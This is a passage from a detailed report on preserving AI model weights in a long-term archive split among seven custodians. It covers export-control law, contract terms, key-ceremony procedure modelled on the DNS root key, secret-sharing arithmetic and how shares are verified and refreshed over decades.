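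By then the government had restricted exports and transfers of two models without using that classification. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

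Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented in several ways. Commerce appeared to treat the model as controlled technology and remote access to it as an export. It justified a worldwide requirement partly by citing a provision about military intelligence in particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

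Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of June, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. The head of the bureau that runs export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

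As of late 2026, no standing American export classification is specific to model weights, but a letter to one company can impose a licence requirement immediately. An archive that only stores weights is still exposed to such a letter, because its foreign custodians receive actual files, whereas Anthropic's customers only used its models remotely. A similar letter would not necessarily require anyone to return shares already abroad, but it could stop the custodians from replacing a member, because even moving a share from one Dutch institution to another could count as a transfer.

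An exemption for encrypted data may help. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions. The material must be unclassified, it must be protected by end-to-end encryption, the encryption must meet a named federal standard or be at least as effective, and nobody may deliberately store the data in an arms-embargoed country. AES-256 can meet the encryption standard if the developer uses suitable software and handles the keys properly. Adding a second layer of ChaCha20 would do no harm, but the developer should rely on the AES layer when dealing with regulators.

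For this exemption, end-to-end encryption means that the data must stay encrypted between the sender's and the recipient's security boundaries, and that neither may give a third party the means of decrypting it. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so a developer could store its own ciphertext in a Dutch safe and keep the whole key at home. That arrangement would easily qualify, but the archive would become unreadable if the developer ceased to exist.

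Split custody is harder to classify. Four or fewer shares are not a means of decryption, but the seven custodians together have been given everything needed for decryption, and they are deliberately outside the developer's security boundary. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether "any third party" refers to each custodian separately or to the whole group.

The developer's case for the exemption is stronger if foreign custodians hold at most four shares, because they could not decrypt anything without an American custodian. But the other three shares would be in the United States, and three refusals are enough to block an opening. This conflict arises for any n and k, because if foreigners hold at most k − 1 of the n shares, Americans hold at least n − k + 1, the number needed for a veto. The revised panel puts five shares abroad to prevent an American veto, which weakens the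 developer's claim to the exemption.

A separate rule also covers the key shares. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a sender who passes on information that gives access to controlled technology needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself, if the sender knows that this would cause an unauthorised release. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted the exemption, it said it did not intend to control keys as separate items. A developer that sends shares abroad under a contract forbidding any unlicensed opening can reasonably say it does not expect an unauthorised release.

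Decrypting the model is legally riskier than shipping the shares. Under another Bureau of Industry and Security rule, anyone who uses access information to release controlled technology needs authorisation to the same extent as if they were exporting it. According to the 2016 explanation, this applies even if they did not know the technology was controlled. Five custodians who decrypted a controlled model in Geneva could therefore break American law, even if the developer had shipped every share legally. Meeting in Boston would not necessarily avoid the problem, because letting a foreign custodian see the weights there can also count as an export.

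Direct sharing, which splits the weights themselves, fits the exemption less well because the developer does not encrypt a file and keep a key. The developer could argue that four shares reveal nothing, which is better protection than the federal standard requires, but it would have to show this. The November 2026 rule also amended the part of the regulations that contains the exemption, so the developer needs current legal advice, and preferably a written opinion from the bureau, before anything leaves the country.

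### Terms to put in the contract

The custodians should all sign a single contract with each other and the developer, so that it still binds them after the developer is gone.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Recall | The developer cannot demand a share or order a custodian to destroy one. |
| Ownership | An independent foundation owns the shares and the encrypted copies. Custodians only keep them safe. |
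| Official demands | A custodian promptly tells the others, unless the law forbids it. It contests demands that seem unlawful and hands over no more than it must. |
| Bankruptcy | A custodian in financial trouble gives early warning. The others may reshare without it. |
| Export | Nobody sends a share to a new country or opens the archive without written legal advice on whether this needs a licence. |
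| Deletion | Every custodian destroys its share after a final order from a court that the contract names. |
| Conflicting laws | A custodian that obeys its own country's law does not break the contract. |
| Governing law | One country's law governs the contract, and arbitrators settle disputes. |

Choosing Swiss law would determine how a tribunal interprets the contract in a dispute between custodians, but it would not stop British police from serving a notice in Manchester. Arbitration suits custodians spread over five countries because more than 170 states have joined a 1958 convention on enforcing arbitral awards.

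A prosecutor might still argue that the arrangement exists to put a model beyond the reach of the courts. An American appeals court considered a similar arrangement for money in FTC v. Affordable Media (1999). A couple accused of running a fraudulent investment scheme had put their profits in a Cook Islands trust. The trust deed required the foreign trustee to refuse if a court forced the couple to ask for the money back. A court ordered them to ask, the trustee refused, and the couple went to jail for contempt. The appeals court did not accept their claim that they could not comply, partly because they had created the obstacle themselves and partly because they still had powers over the trust.

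A developer would look as if it were evading the courts if it split its weights a week after being sued, or if its contract told custodians to stop cooperating once a court intervened. It would look less suspect if it set up the archive before any dispute, published the rules, and kept no private way of getting the model back. Its most persuasive answer to the charge of evasion is a clause requiring custodians to delete their shares under a valid court order. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models already makes an exception for legal orders to delete, and a custody contract can set out a procedure for such orders, with named courts, time for appeals, and proof of destruction. Custodians in Japan would then carry out an American judgment that American courts could not have enforced against them.

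The clause on deletion orders gives up some protection, because a government that controls one of the named courts could use it to destroy a model for bad reasons. The contract should therefore name few courts and require the order to be final. Even with the clause, a judge who wants to read the weights as evidence still has to persuade five custodians. But a scheme that promised to ignore deletion orders would struggle to recruit custodians, because a university's lawyers would be unlikely to let the university sign.

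## Running the key ceremony

Someone has to create the key, split it and give the shares to the custodians without keeping a copy. Organisations with one critical key do this at a key ceremony, where participants follow a written script on camera and in front of witnesses. The best-documented ceremonies are those for the internet's root signing key.

### Rules for the internet's root key

The internet's naming system uses digital signatures so that a computer looking up a website can check that nobody has altered the answer. The root key signs the keys at the top of this system, so all the other signatures ultimately depend on it.

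An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates the key in two secure buildings, in California and Virginia, and publishes its rules under the name IANA. The key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without exposing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (October 2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate a device. None of the seven may be affiliated with ICANN, the operator or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

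The officers never handle the root key. Each has a metal key to a deposit box inside a safe in the building, and the box holds a smartcard in a sealed bag. One officer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that staff do the signing while the officers check seals and serial numbers against the script.

A separate 5-of-7 split protects the backups. The operator encrypts copies of the root key with a second key, splits that second key into seven shares and gives the shares to outsiders, who keep them in bank deposit boxes or similar places. This closely resembles an archive of encrypted weights with a split key, but the encrypted backups stay in the operator's safes, so five dishonest share holders would still have to get into the building.

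ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to reach and activate a device. It puts the chance of a dishonest group below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The outside officers provide only part of this protection, since the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270. The other four people required are staff who control the doors and safes. With two people available for each of those jobs, the chance that dishonest people could fill all the required roles is about one in three million. But this assumes that staff members' dishonesty is independent, although they all work for ICANN or its affiliate.

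The policy also sets every smartcard's PIN to 11223344 and publishes it. The operator can do this because a thief who could use the PIN would already have got through several locked doors, two safes and three deposit boxes. A secret PIN would add little protection, and an officer who needed it only once or twice a year might forget it. The policy does not give this reason, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Password Policy* (2025) relies on similar reasoning when it lets passwords last indefinitely. Packet Clearing House, another operator, prints the same PIN in its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2012). An archive's custodian who keeps a share in a good safe should likewise hesitate to add a password that someone must remember until 2055.

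Anyone can follow the ceremonies through the advance draft script, live broadcast and recordings that IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* offers. The recordings show that even practised teams depart from the script. An officer writing for LACNIC (2025) noted that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without an exception, and a broken safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days. Like the operator, an archive's organisers should record each exception as an incident. They should also reserve a spare day and agree beforehand who can stop the ceremony.

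### A procedure for weights

This example uses the 2 TB model from earlier. Each of seven custodians receives a full encrypted copy, and any five of them together can recover the key. The developer organises the ceremony.

| Step | What can go wrong | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and fingerprint the files | Someone picks the wrong version or forgets the tokenizer | A file list with hashes that two people calculated separately |
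| 2. Run the model from those files | A necessary program is missing | Test prompts and the model's outputs |
| 3. Create the key on an isolated device | The random numbers are predictable | Serial numbers, software hashes, a witnessed account of how people added randomness |
| 4. Encrypt the files | Some files stay readable, or the program hides the key in its output | Hashes of the encrypted files |
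| 5. Split the key | The shares are inconsistent, or only one brand of device can read them | Public check values and a description of the format |
| 6. Have each custodian verify its share | The custodian checks a screen but takes home a faulty copy | A signed statement from each custodian |
| 7. Recover the key and decrypt a test copy | The test succeeds only because the computer still has the key | Hashes that match step 1, and the same outputs as step 2 |
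| 8. Send everything by separate couriers | Someone copies the shares on the way | Unbroken numbered seals and signed receipts |
| 9. Publish the fingerprints and the record | The recording reveals a share | Identical copies of the signed script in several places |
| 10. Destroy the temporary key and, if the aim is to prevent release, every other complete copy | A forgotten copy survives | Destroyed hardware, deletion logs and sworn statements |

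### Checking that it is the right model

The developer freezes the files and hashes each one, including the architecture, tokenizer, inference code and every required software library. Two people should calculate the hashes on separate computers. At the ceremony, an engineer the custodians know can read the hashes aloud while the custodians compare them with their own results. The root operator allows a similar check, in which a Verisign representative reads a hash over a speakerphone.

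Matching hashes don't show that these were the right files, and a developer may have dozens of nearly identical versions from different stages of training. So the developer should also run the model from the frozen files and compare it with the version that customers use. The test computer should have no network connection, or it might silently download a library that the archive lacks.

It is more reliable to compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, allowing for small differences, than to compare the text of its answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so different chips can produce slightly different results from the same weights, and one changed word can alter the rest of an answer. Custodians should choose some of the prompts on the day, so that a dishonest developer can't substitute a cheaper model prepared for a known test. The prompts and probabilities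 then go into the archive to help whoever restarts the model decades later.

### Predictable random numbers

When the root operator receives a new security device, staff compare its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with information the manufacturer sent separately. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires this check before anyone uses the device. The check would detect a device swapped in transit, but not a genuine device that generates bad random numbers.

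Coldcard, a small device for keeping bitcoin keys offline, had this fault. On 30 July 2026 thieves began emptying wallets without touching the devices. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*, reported losses of about 1,816 bitcoins by 3 August. CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026) gives a later count of about 1,779 bitcoins from more than 8,600 addresses.

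Coinkite intended its Coldcard devices to generate keys with a hardware random-number generator. After a software change in 2021, the devices instead used a simple program that started from the chip's serial number and clock readings. Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware* traces the mistake to a safety check that tested whether a setting existed but not whether it was switched on.

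Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) estimates that an attacker had to search about 2⁴⁰ possibilities on the older models and 2⁷² on later ones, instead of the intended 2¹²⁸. At a million guesses a second, searching 2⁴⁰ possibilities takes about 13 days. Reviewers had confirmed that the code for the hardware generator was present, but not that the device used it to make keys. Inspecting the keys would not have revealed the problem either, because the program's output looked random.

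If an archive's key were this predictable, a thief with a copy of the ciphertext could decrypt the model without any shares. Even a strong key would be at risk if the random numbers used to split it were predictable. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the dealer hid the secret 42 with the random numbers 17 and 5, and custodian 1's share was 64. A thief who could predict 17 and 5 would need only that share to recover the secret, since 64 − 17 − 5 = 42.

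Block describes the same weakness in a Coldcard feature that splits a wallet's secret into parts. If a generator had only 2³² possible outputs, a thief with one share and the ciphertext could try them all in 72 minutes at a million guesses per second, no matter how high the threshold was.

Rolling dice is a good defence. Coinkite considers a key safe from this fault if its owner added at least 50 fair, private rolls when creating it. Each roll adds about 2.6 bits of randomness, so a 256-bit key needs 100 rolls, and the four random numbers in a 5-of-7 split need 400 more. A custodian with ten dice can make all 500 rolls in 50 throws. If every custodian enters a full set and the device combines all the sets with its own random numbers, the result is unpredictable as long as one custodian is honest.

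A malicious device could still steer the result by choosing its numbers after the dice rolls are entered. To prevent this, the device should print a hash of its numbers before anyone enters a roll, then reveal the numbers privately to the custodians afterwards so they can check the calculation. The cameras must not record the numbers or the dice.

### Encrypting, splitting and testing

Hardware security modules are built to handle keys rather than terabytes of data, so an offline computer has to do most of the encryption. At one gigabyte per second, this takes about 33 minutes. Writing the result to seven hard drives at once takes nearly three hours at 200 megabytes per second. Because the computer handles keys that can decrypt the files, the developer must destroy it too at the end.

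The shares should leave the device as plain numbers in a published format, not as files that only one manufacturer's equipment can read. ICANN said in 2026 that an upgrade to new security devices had forced it to create a new root key. An archive with the same problem couldn't solve it by creating another key, because only the old key can decrypt its files.

Each custodian then checks its share on its own computer, using the verifiable secret sharing described earlier. The custodian should read the share from the metal plate or card that will go into its safe, because it is easy to make a mistake when copying 64 characters by hand.

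Next, five custodians enter their shares into a different computer from the one that encrypted the files. Five correct shares are enough to recover the key and to calculate what the other two shares should be. In the 3-of-5 example, the first three shares are 64, 96 and 41, so the fourth should be 3·41 − 3·96 + 64 = −101. Adding 97 twice gives 93, which is custodian 4's share. If both remaining shares match in the 5-of-7 ceremony, all 21 groups of five will recover the same key. The root operator similarly tests its backup key by rebuilding it from the shares on other devices before handing out the shares.

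The computer should decrypt one complete copy, since decrypting only a sample could miss a damaged file. If the hashes match those from step 1 and the model passes the stored tests, the custodians only need to confirm that the other six encrypted copies are identical to the one they tested.

### Sending the shares and publishing the record

Custodians who attend the ceremony can take their own shares home. If couriers deliver the shares, each courier should carry only one, and the ciphertext should travel separately. The root operator tells its couriers not to travel as a group, and they all check the seals when the packages arrive. If anyone loses track of a package, the operator treats the key inside as compromised and never uses it. The operator waits until every building has its copy before putting a new key into service.

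The developer should follow both rules while it still has the readable weights. If a parcel goes missing during that time, the developer can repeat the ceremony with a new key and new ciphertext. After the developer has deleted the weights, a missing parcel could bring the archive one share closer to permanent loss. Opaque bags are also sensible, because a courier could photograph a number through clear plastic without breaking the seal.

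The public record should include the signed script, the software versions, any exceptions and the hashes of the encrypted files. The hashes of the unencrypted weights are better left with the custodians, because someone buying stolen files could use them to confirm the files were genuine. The organisers must check the recording for visible dice, screens and shares before releasing it, so a live broadcast is riskier here than at a root ceremony.

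BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* argues that a quiet, automated procedure can be as well governed as a ceremony if it has the same separation of powers, evidence and conditions for stopping. This seems right, because seven people in a locked room provide very little oversight if they all watch a screen that the organiser controls.

### An organiser who keeps the key

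A dishonest organiser could alter the encryption program so that it saves the key. With that key and one custodian's copy of the ciphertext, the organiser could decrypt the model alone. The program might even hide the key in the encrypted files, disguised as one of the random-looking values that ciphers use. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described attacks of this kind in *The Dark Side of "Black-Box" Cryptography* (1996). (Yung later lost the key in the IACR election.)

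The custodians can make this harder by buying the computer themselves, checking the program's hash against that of a public version that outsiders have reviewed, and destroying the computer afterwards. They can also require the program to use a counter wherever the cipher allows it, which leaves fewer random-looking values that could hide a key.

Distributed key generation lets the custodians create the key without an organiser. Each custodian picks a secret number, splits it and gives every custodian a share. Everyone then adds up the shares they have received. Suppose three custodians want a 2-of-3 key, modulo 97, and choose the lines 20 + 5x, 70 + 30x and 49 + 11x. Custodian 1 receives 25, 3 and 60, which add up to 88. Custodian 2 receives 30, 33 and 71, which add up to 134, or 37 modulo 97. Together they can calculate 2·88 − 37 = 139, or 42 modulo 97. This is the key, which nobody knew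 until then, and it equals the sum of the three secret numbers (20 + 70 + 49) modulo 97.

Distributed key generation protects an archive less than it seems to, because some computer still has to assemble the key to encrypt the weights. The custodians could avoid this with multi-party computation, but that would be slow for 2 TB. A dishonest developer also doesn't need the key if it secretly keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights. Combining everyone's dice rolls on one well-guarded computer is simpler and protects against most of the same failures. Distributed generation is more useful when an outside firm runs the ceremony and should never be able to read the model.

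It could also save work for a developer that retires several models a year. As in the IACR election, the custodians could jointly create a public encryption key and keep shares of the private key. The developer could then add each new model to the archive without another ceremony. But most established methods for doing this are vulnerable to quantum computers, as described earlier.

### Why a lost decryption key is worse than a lost signing key

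IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) describes the response if the root key disappeared. The operator would notice by the next ceremony at the latest, when Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. The operator would publish at least a temporary replacement within 48 hours and give network operators 30 days' notice to install it. Computers that missed the change would stop working properly, but the internet would recover. The operator also replaces the key routinely. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the next switch for 11 October 2026, and ICANN reported beforehand that over 95% of the reporting systems that check signatures had accepted the new key.

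Nobody can replace a lost decryption key with one that opens the old ciphertext. If a signing key is stolen, the root operator can revoke it so that computers stop trusting its signatures, but a stolen decryption key can't be revoked and keeps working on any old ciphertext the thief can get.

The root operator also uses its key every three months, so it discovers faults quickly, and anyone with the public key can check that a ceremony worked. An archive may stay unopened for decades, and outsiders cannot tell whether its encrypted files contain a model or random noise. The developer should therefore keep the unencrypted weights for some months after the ceremony, until five custodians have recovered the key again from the shares in their safes. The delay exposes the weights to theft for longer, but a mistake discovered after they are deleted may be impossible to correct.

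### Destroying the key and the other copies

When the root operator retires a key, staff delete it from each device, verify that it is gone and destroy any backups that contain it. The developer should do the same with the temporary key and then physically destroy the computers and drives from the ceremony, including those from the test recoveries. Overwriting a solid-state drive isn't enough, because it can leave old data in spare areas that ordinary commands don't reach.

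If the archive is only meant to prevent loss, the developer can stop there. If the archive is also meant to prevent release, the developer has to check that no court has ordered it to keep its other copies, then find them all. Besides the backups, serving machines and cloud partners mentioned earlier, it should search its training machines and the computers of its employees and outside testers. It must also look for close variants of the model, such as compressed versions and copies saved in the last days of training, which a search for matching hashes will miss.

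Even a thorough search can't prove that no copy remains. A computer can prove that it has a file by answering questions about the contents, but this method can't show that a file is absent. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik found a partial solution for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). The tester sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory and asks for it back. If the device returns it correctly, it had no room to keep anything else. This works when the tester knows exactly how much memory the device has and can stop it from getting outside help. The test can't detect a copy on a hard drive in someone's desk or one that thieves took a year earlier.

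The developer will have fewer copies to search for if it encrypts stored weights from the start and keeps the keys in a few security devices. Destroying those keys would make the encrypted backups useless, including any the developer had forgotten. For other copies, it can collect deletion logs, certificates from its cloud partners, an independent auditor's findings and sworn statements from named executives. These make lying riskier and mean that more people would have to take part in the lie. The published record should list the copies the developer found and destroyed, without claiming that there were no others.

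## Keeping the shares usable for decades

Custodians have so little to do in a normal year that one could lose its share without anybody noticing. In the earlier 30-year example, a 5-of-7 archive had a 69% chance of losing the model if nobody replaced lost shares, but only a 0.8% chance if the custodians replaced each one within the year. To get the lower figure, somebody has to check every share every year and know how to replace a missing one.

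### A share in a New York bank

Seven outsiders hold shares of the key that decrypts the root key's backups. One of them, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Kim Davies, who runs the IANA team, described what happened afterward.

The operator had no emergency contact for Kaminsky and found his relatives because they were giving press interviews. His parents knew about his role, but he had properly kept the share's location secret from them. They worked out that it was probably in a bank in New York, although he had lived in San Francisco. Settling his affairs took many months. The family then flew to New York, where the bank drilled open his deposit box. The smartcard was inside, still in its sealed bag from 2010.

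The operator's later procedure tells share holders to record where they keep their shares and says they should name an emergency contact. At the workshop, Steve Crocker suggested also splitting the record of each location, so that several people would have to cooperate to read it. An archive's custodians are institutions, which outlast their staff, but each should still name at least two people who can reach the safe.

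Davies also told the audience that four of the seven shares were enough to recover the backup key, but the operator's written rules require five. An archive's organisers should engrave the threshold on every plate.

The operator's experience gives a rough check on the 2% yearly loss rate assumed earlier. Seven people held shares for 11 years, a total of 77 custodian-years, and a 2% rate would produce about 1.5 losses over that time. Davies reported that one share was out of reach for months but none was permanently lost. This is consistent with a 2% rate, but also with a much lower one. Crocker pointed out that the operator had a decade of data on absences but none on collusion.

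The cards might also have failed without anyone noticing, because nobody had tested them since 2010. The yearly inventory relied on the holders' word that their shares were safe, and a smartcard can stop working even if its seal is intact. Davies wanted to test and replace the cards every five to ten years. The operator reissued them in April 2024, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024).

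### Proving possession without revealing the share

A custodian can use the check values that the dealer published at the start to prove that it still has a readable share. In the example of Feldman's method, anyone could use those values to calculate 269, which is 16^41 modulo 389, where 41 is custodian 3's share. In 1989, the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a way to prove knowledge of such an exponent.

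Custodian 3 picks a random number, say 10, and sends the assessor 16¹⁰, which is 216. The assessor replies with a random challenge, say 5. The custodian multiplies its share by 5, adds its random number to get 215, and sends back the remainder modulo 97, which is 21. The assessor then calculates 16²¹ and 216 · 269⁵. Both equal 5, so the answer is correct.

Without the share, the custodian would have had about one chance in 97 of passing, and practically none with numbers of realistic size. The assessor learns nothing about 41 because the random number hides it. The custodian must pick a new random number each time, because two answers using the same one would reveal the share. A similar proof works with Pedersen's check values, which suit an archive better.

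To prove that a share is still readable, someone has to open the safe and type its 64 characters into a computer that has never been online. This briefly exposes the share, but the small risk seems worth taking every year because the test reveals a misread or damaged plate, which a photograph of a sealed bag cannot do.

### Replacing what is missing

IANA requires one recovery procedure if two to four of the seven shares are permanently lost and another if more than four are. It can presumably treat the loss of two shares like the loss of four because its security devices still contain the backup key and can produce new shares. An archive has no such device, so under a 5-of-7 rule its custodians can repair only one or two losses. After a third, they can only search for the missing shares, as Kaminsky's parents did, or hope that the developer still has a copy of the model. The custodians should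 therefore repair a single loss within months and hold an emergency meeting if two shares are missing.

Suppose custodian 4 in the 3-of-5 example loses its share, 93. Any three of the others could calculate it, as in the test at the key ceremony, but anyone who saw all three shares could also calculate the secret. They can avoid this by disguising their shares first.

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 agree on a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 4, such as 3x² − 2x − 40. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are −39, −32 and −19. They add these to their shares, 64, 96 and 41, and send custodian 4 the results, 25, 64 and 22. Custodian 4 calculates 25 − 3·64 + 3·22 = −101, and adding 97 twice gives its share, 93. Calculating the secret from the same numbers would give 3·25 − 3·64 + 22 = −95, which becomes 2 after adding 97, instead of 42. Each of the three should contribute part of the polynomial, so that none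 of them alone can tell custodian 4 which values to subtract to recover the original shares.

This is enough if a fire destroyed the plate. If the plate is missing, a thief may have it, so the custodians should replace every share.

### Changing the shares but not the secret

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how to refresh the shares without assembling the secret. Each custodian picks a random polynomial whose constant term is zero and gives every custodian, including itself, the polynomial's value at that custodian's number. Each custodian then adds the values it receives to its old share to get a new one. The secret stays the same because it is the value at x = 0, where all the added polynomials are zero.

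Suppose the custodians' polynomials add up to 30x + 11x². All arithmetic is again modulo 97.

| Custodian | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 41 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 41 | 92 | 36 |
| 4 | 93 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 37 | 95 |

The first three new shares still give 3·8 − 3·6 + 36 = 42. A thief who stole shares 1 and 2 before the change and share 3 after it would get 3·64 − 3·96 + 36 = −60, which is 37 modulo 97. The three stolen shares are equally consistent with every possible secret.

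A dishonest custodian could use a polynomial with a constant term of 1 instead of 0, which would change the shared secret to 43. The verifiable sharing described earlier detects this. Any base raised to the power zero is 1, so everyone can check that the published value is 1. The custodians should complete these checks before they destroy anything.

The custodians must then destroy the old shares, because any three of those shares still produce 42. In a 5-of-7 archive, the old set becomes useless once three custodians have destroyed every copy of their old shares, because only four remain. One custodian who forgets to destroy a copy therefore does little harm, unless a thief has already copied four other old shares.

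Herzberg and colleagues describe a secret that has to last five years. With weekly resharing, a thief has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough places. An archive can reshare less often. Under the earlier assumptions, resharing every five years lowers the 30-year chance that a thief gets five of seven shares from about 1.5% to 0.003%. Yearly resharing would reduce it further, but at that level dishonest custodians and faulty software are probably bigger risks.

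The custodians should reshare in person or by courier, because an eavesdropper who recorded encrypted messages during a resharing and later broke the encryption could work out how the old shares became the new ones. In *Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores*, Smith (2024) prefers storage providers that reshare automatically, perhaps once a year, because he thinks it unrealistic to expect users to watch over every provider for decades. His concern is reasonable, but automatic resharing requires networked computers that can read the shares, and an archive with seven metal plates can do without such computers.

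The choice is harder when custodians hold shares of the weights themselves instead of a key, because resharing then moves far more data. Seven custodians who reshare a 32-byte key send each other 42 messages, 1,344 bytes in total. If they reshared a 2 TB model directly, they would exchange 84 TB.

### New custodians and new thresholds

When a holder of a root-key share resigns, they can hand the sealed bag to a successor while an administrator and a witness check its serial number. IANA lets them do this wherever is convenient. The successor receives the same share, and the seal is the only evidence that nobody copied it. An archive could do the same after a friendly departure and reshare at the next meeting.

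Resharing can also change the members and the threshold together. Suppose the custodians move the secret from the 3-of-5 group to three new institutions under a 2-of-3 rule. Custodians 1, 2 and 3, whose shares are now 8, 6 and 36, each split their share with a straight line, say 8 + 20x, 6 + 50x and 36 + 7x. The first new custodian receives the values at x = 1, which are 28, 56 and 43, and combines them with the usual multipliers: 3·28 − 3·56 + 43 = −41, which is 56 modulo 97. The second receives the values at x = 2, which are 48, 9 and 50, and gets 70. Together these two can calculate the secret as 2·56 − 70 = 42, although nobody assembled it during the move.

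Any three of the five old custodians were enough, so the departing ones didn't all have to take part. An archive can therefore drop a bankrupt or careless custodian without its help. Raising the threshold works the same way, but the higher threshold adds no protection while enough old shares survive to meet the lower one.

### Closed borders and a discontinued device

The root operator planned to change its key in 2021 and did so in 2026. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) gives two causes for the delay, the first being the pandemic, which prevented the outside officers from travelling in 2020 and 2021. To reduce the number of meetings, the operator signed three quarters' worth of keys at once in April 2020 and again in February 2021, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

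IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets officers who cannot attend send their deposit-box keys by courier, and as a last resort staff can drill the boxes open while being filmed. This works because the officers' smartcards are already in the operator's building, but an archive's shares are in seven safes around the world, so its organisers need a tested procedure for resharing by courier. They can also postpone the resharing, though extending the interval from five years to seven raises the chance that a thief gets five shares in that interval from about 5 in a million to 27 in a million.

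The second cause was a discontinued product. In April 2023 the operator announced that the maker of its security devices would stop producing them. According to the copy of that announcement in the forum thread *dns security and key ceremonies*, the devices could not export a key to another maker's equipment. The operator generated its planned new key anyway. That July, IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* reported that the operator had bought spare devices and would probably abandon the key. The operator did abandon it, and generated another in 2024 on a different maker's devices.

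The new key went into use on 11 October 2026. Four days later, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned and that it was still assessing whether problems reported on some systems were related. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator whose older mail servers stopped finding signed domains, and a router whose firmware contained only the old key.

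The operator's supplier warned it clearly and left it time to react. Nobody will notify an archive's custodians when the last drive that can read their tapes goes out of production, so the yearly inventory should list every device and format the archive depends on and note whether anyone still sells it.

### Checking the encrypted files

Each custodian also has a 2 TB encrypted file, which can decay unnoticed on a hard drive. Asking for the file's hash proves little, because a custodian could write down the hash and later lose the file.

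An assessor can check that two custodians have the file by sending both the same fresh random number, without telling either who the other is. Each custodian hashes the number together with the whole file. All seven files are identical, so if the answers match, both custodians almost certainly have the file, unless they helped each other cheat. Reading the whole file takes nearly three hours, which is acceptable once a year.

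Cryptographers have developed quicker checks for companies that store files with cloud providers. In *PORs: Proofs of Retrievability for Large Files* (2007), Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski hide random check blocks in an encrypted file, where the blocks look like the rest of the data. The owner later asks for a few of them. A provider that has lost much of the file will have lost some check blocks too, and an error-correcting code can repair damage too small for the test to detect.

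In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007), Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues instead attach a short tag to every block. The owner asks about randomly chosen blocks, and the provider combines those blocks and their tags into one short answer. If 1% of the blocks are missing, a test of 460 blocks has a 99% chance of detecting the loss, because the chance that all 460 are intact is 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%. With one-megabyte blocks, the provider reads 460 megabytes instead of 2 TB. In one version, anyone can check the answers, not just the owner.

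The full hash is better for the custodians themselves. A sample of 460 blocks would almost always miss a single damaged block among two million, but the damage would change the hash, and the custodians could then replace that block from another copy. The tags are more useful for convincing outsiders.

Hard drives wear out even in a safe, so each custodian should keep its share on two drives from different makers and copy it to new ones every five years. Once the hashes of the old and new copies match, the custodian should destroy the old drives.

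### When a cipher weakens

If AES began to look weak, encrypting the existing ciphertext with a second cipher would be safer than decrypting the weights and encrypting them again, which would put readable weights on a computer for the first time in years. The custodians would then split the second key in the same way as the first and record the order in which the two ciphers were applied.

Adding a new layer of encryption does not protect copies that a thief already has, so Smith calls re-encryption "clearly insufficient" and proposes direct sharing instead. Old copies may also survive in backups and on replaced drives, so custodians must destroy those drives even though the contents are encrypted.

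Organisations can be slow to replace an algorithm. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* allows four years, from 2027 to 2030, to move the root key from RSA to the elliptic-curve method ECDSA P-256. The operator can reverse each stage until it revokes the old key. In October Domain Brief reported that ICANN would carry out the plan unchanged. If Filippo Valsorda is right in his guess that widely used 256-bit curves, which include P-256, were the reason for December's American warning, ICANN has chosen the wrong replacement.

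An archive's custodians can move much faster, because they have only seven files to change and don't have to wait for other people to update their computers. They should still keep the old ciphertext until they have confirmed in a trial that removing the new layer gives back the same file.

### Keeping the model runnable

A model archived in 2026 comes with software written for particular chips that may be impossible to buy in 2050. Storing a few of the chips helps for a while, but they age and need matching boards and drivers.

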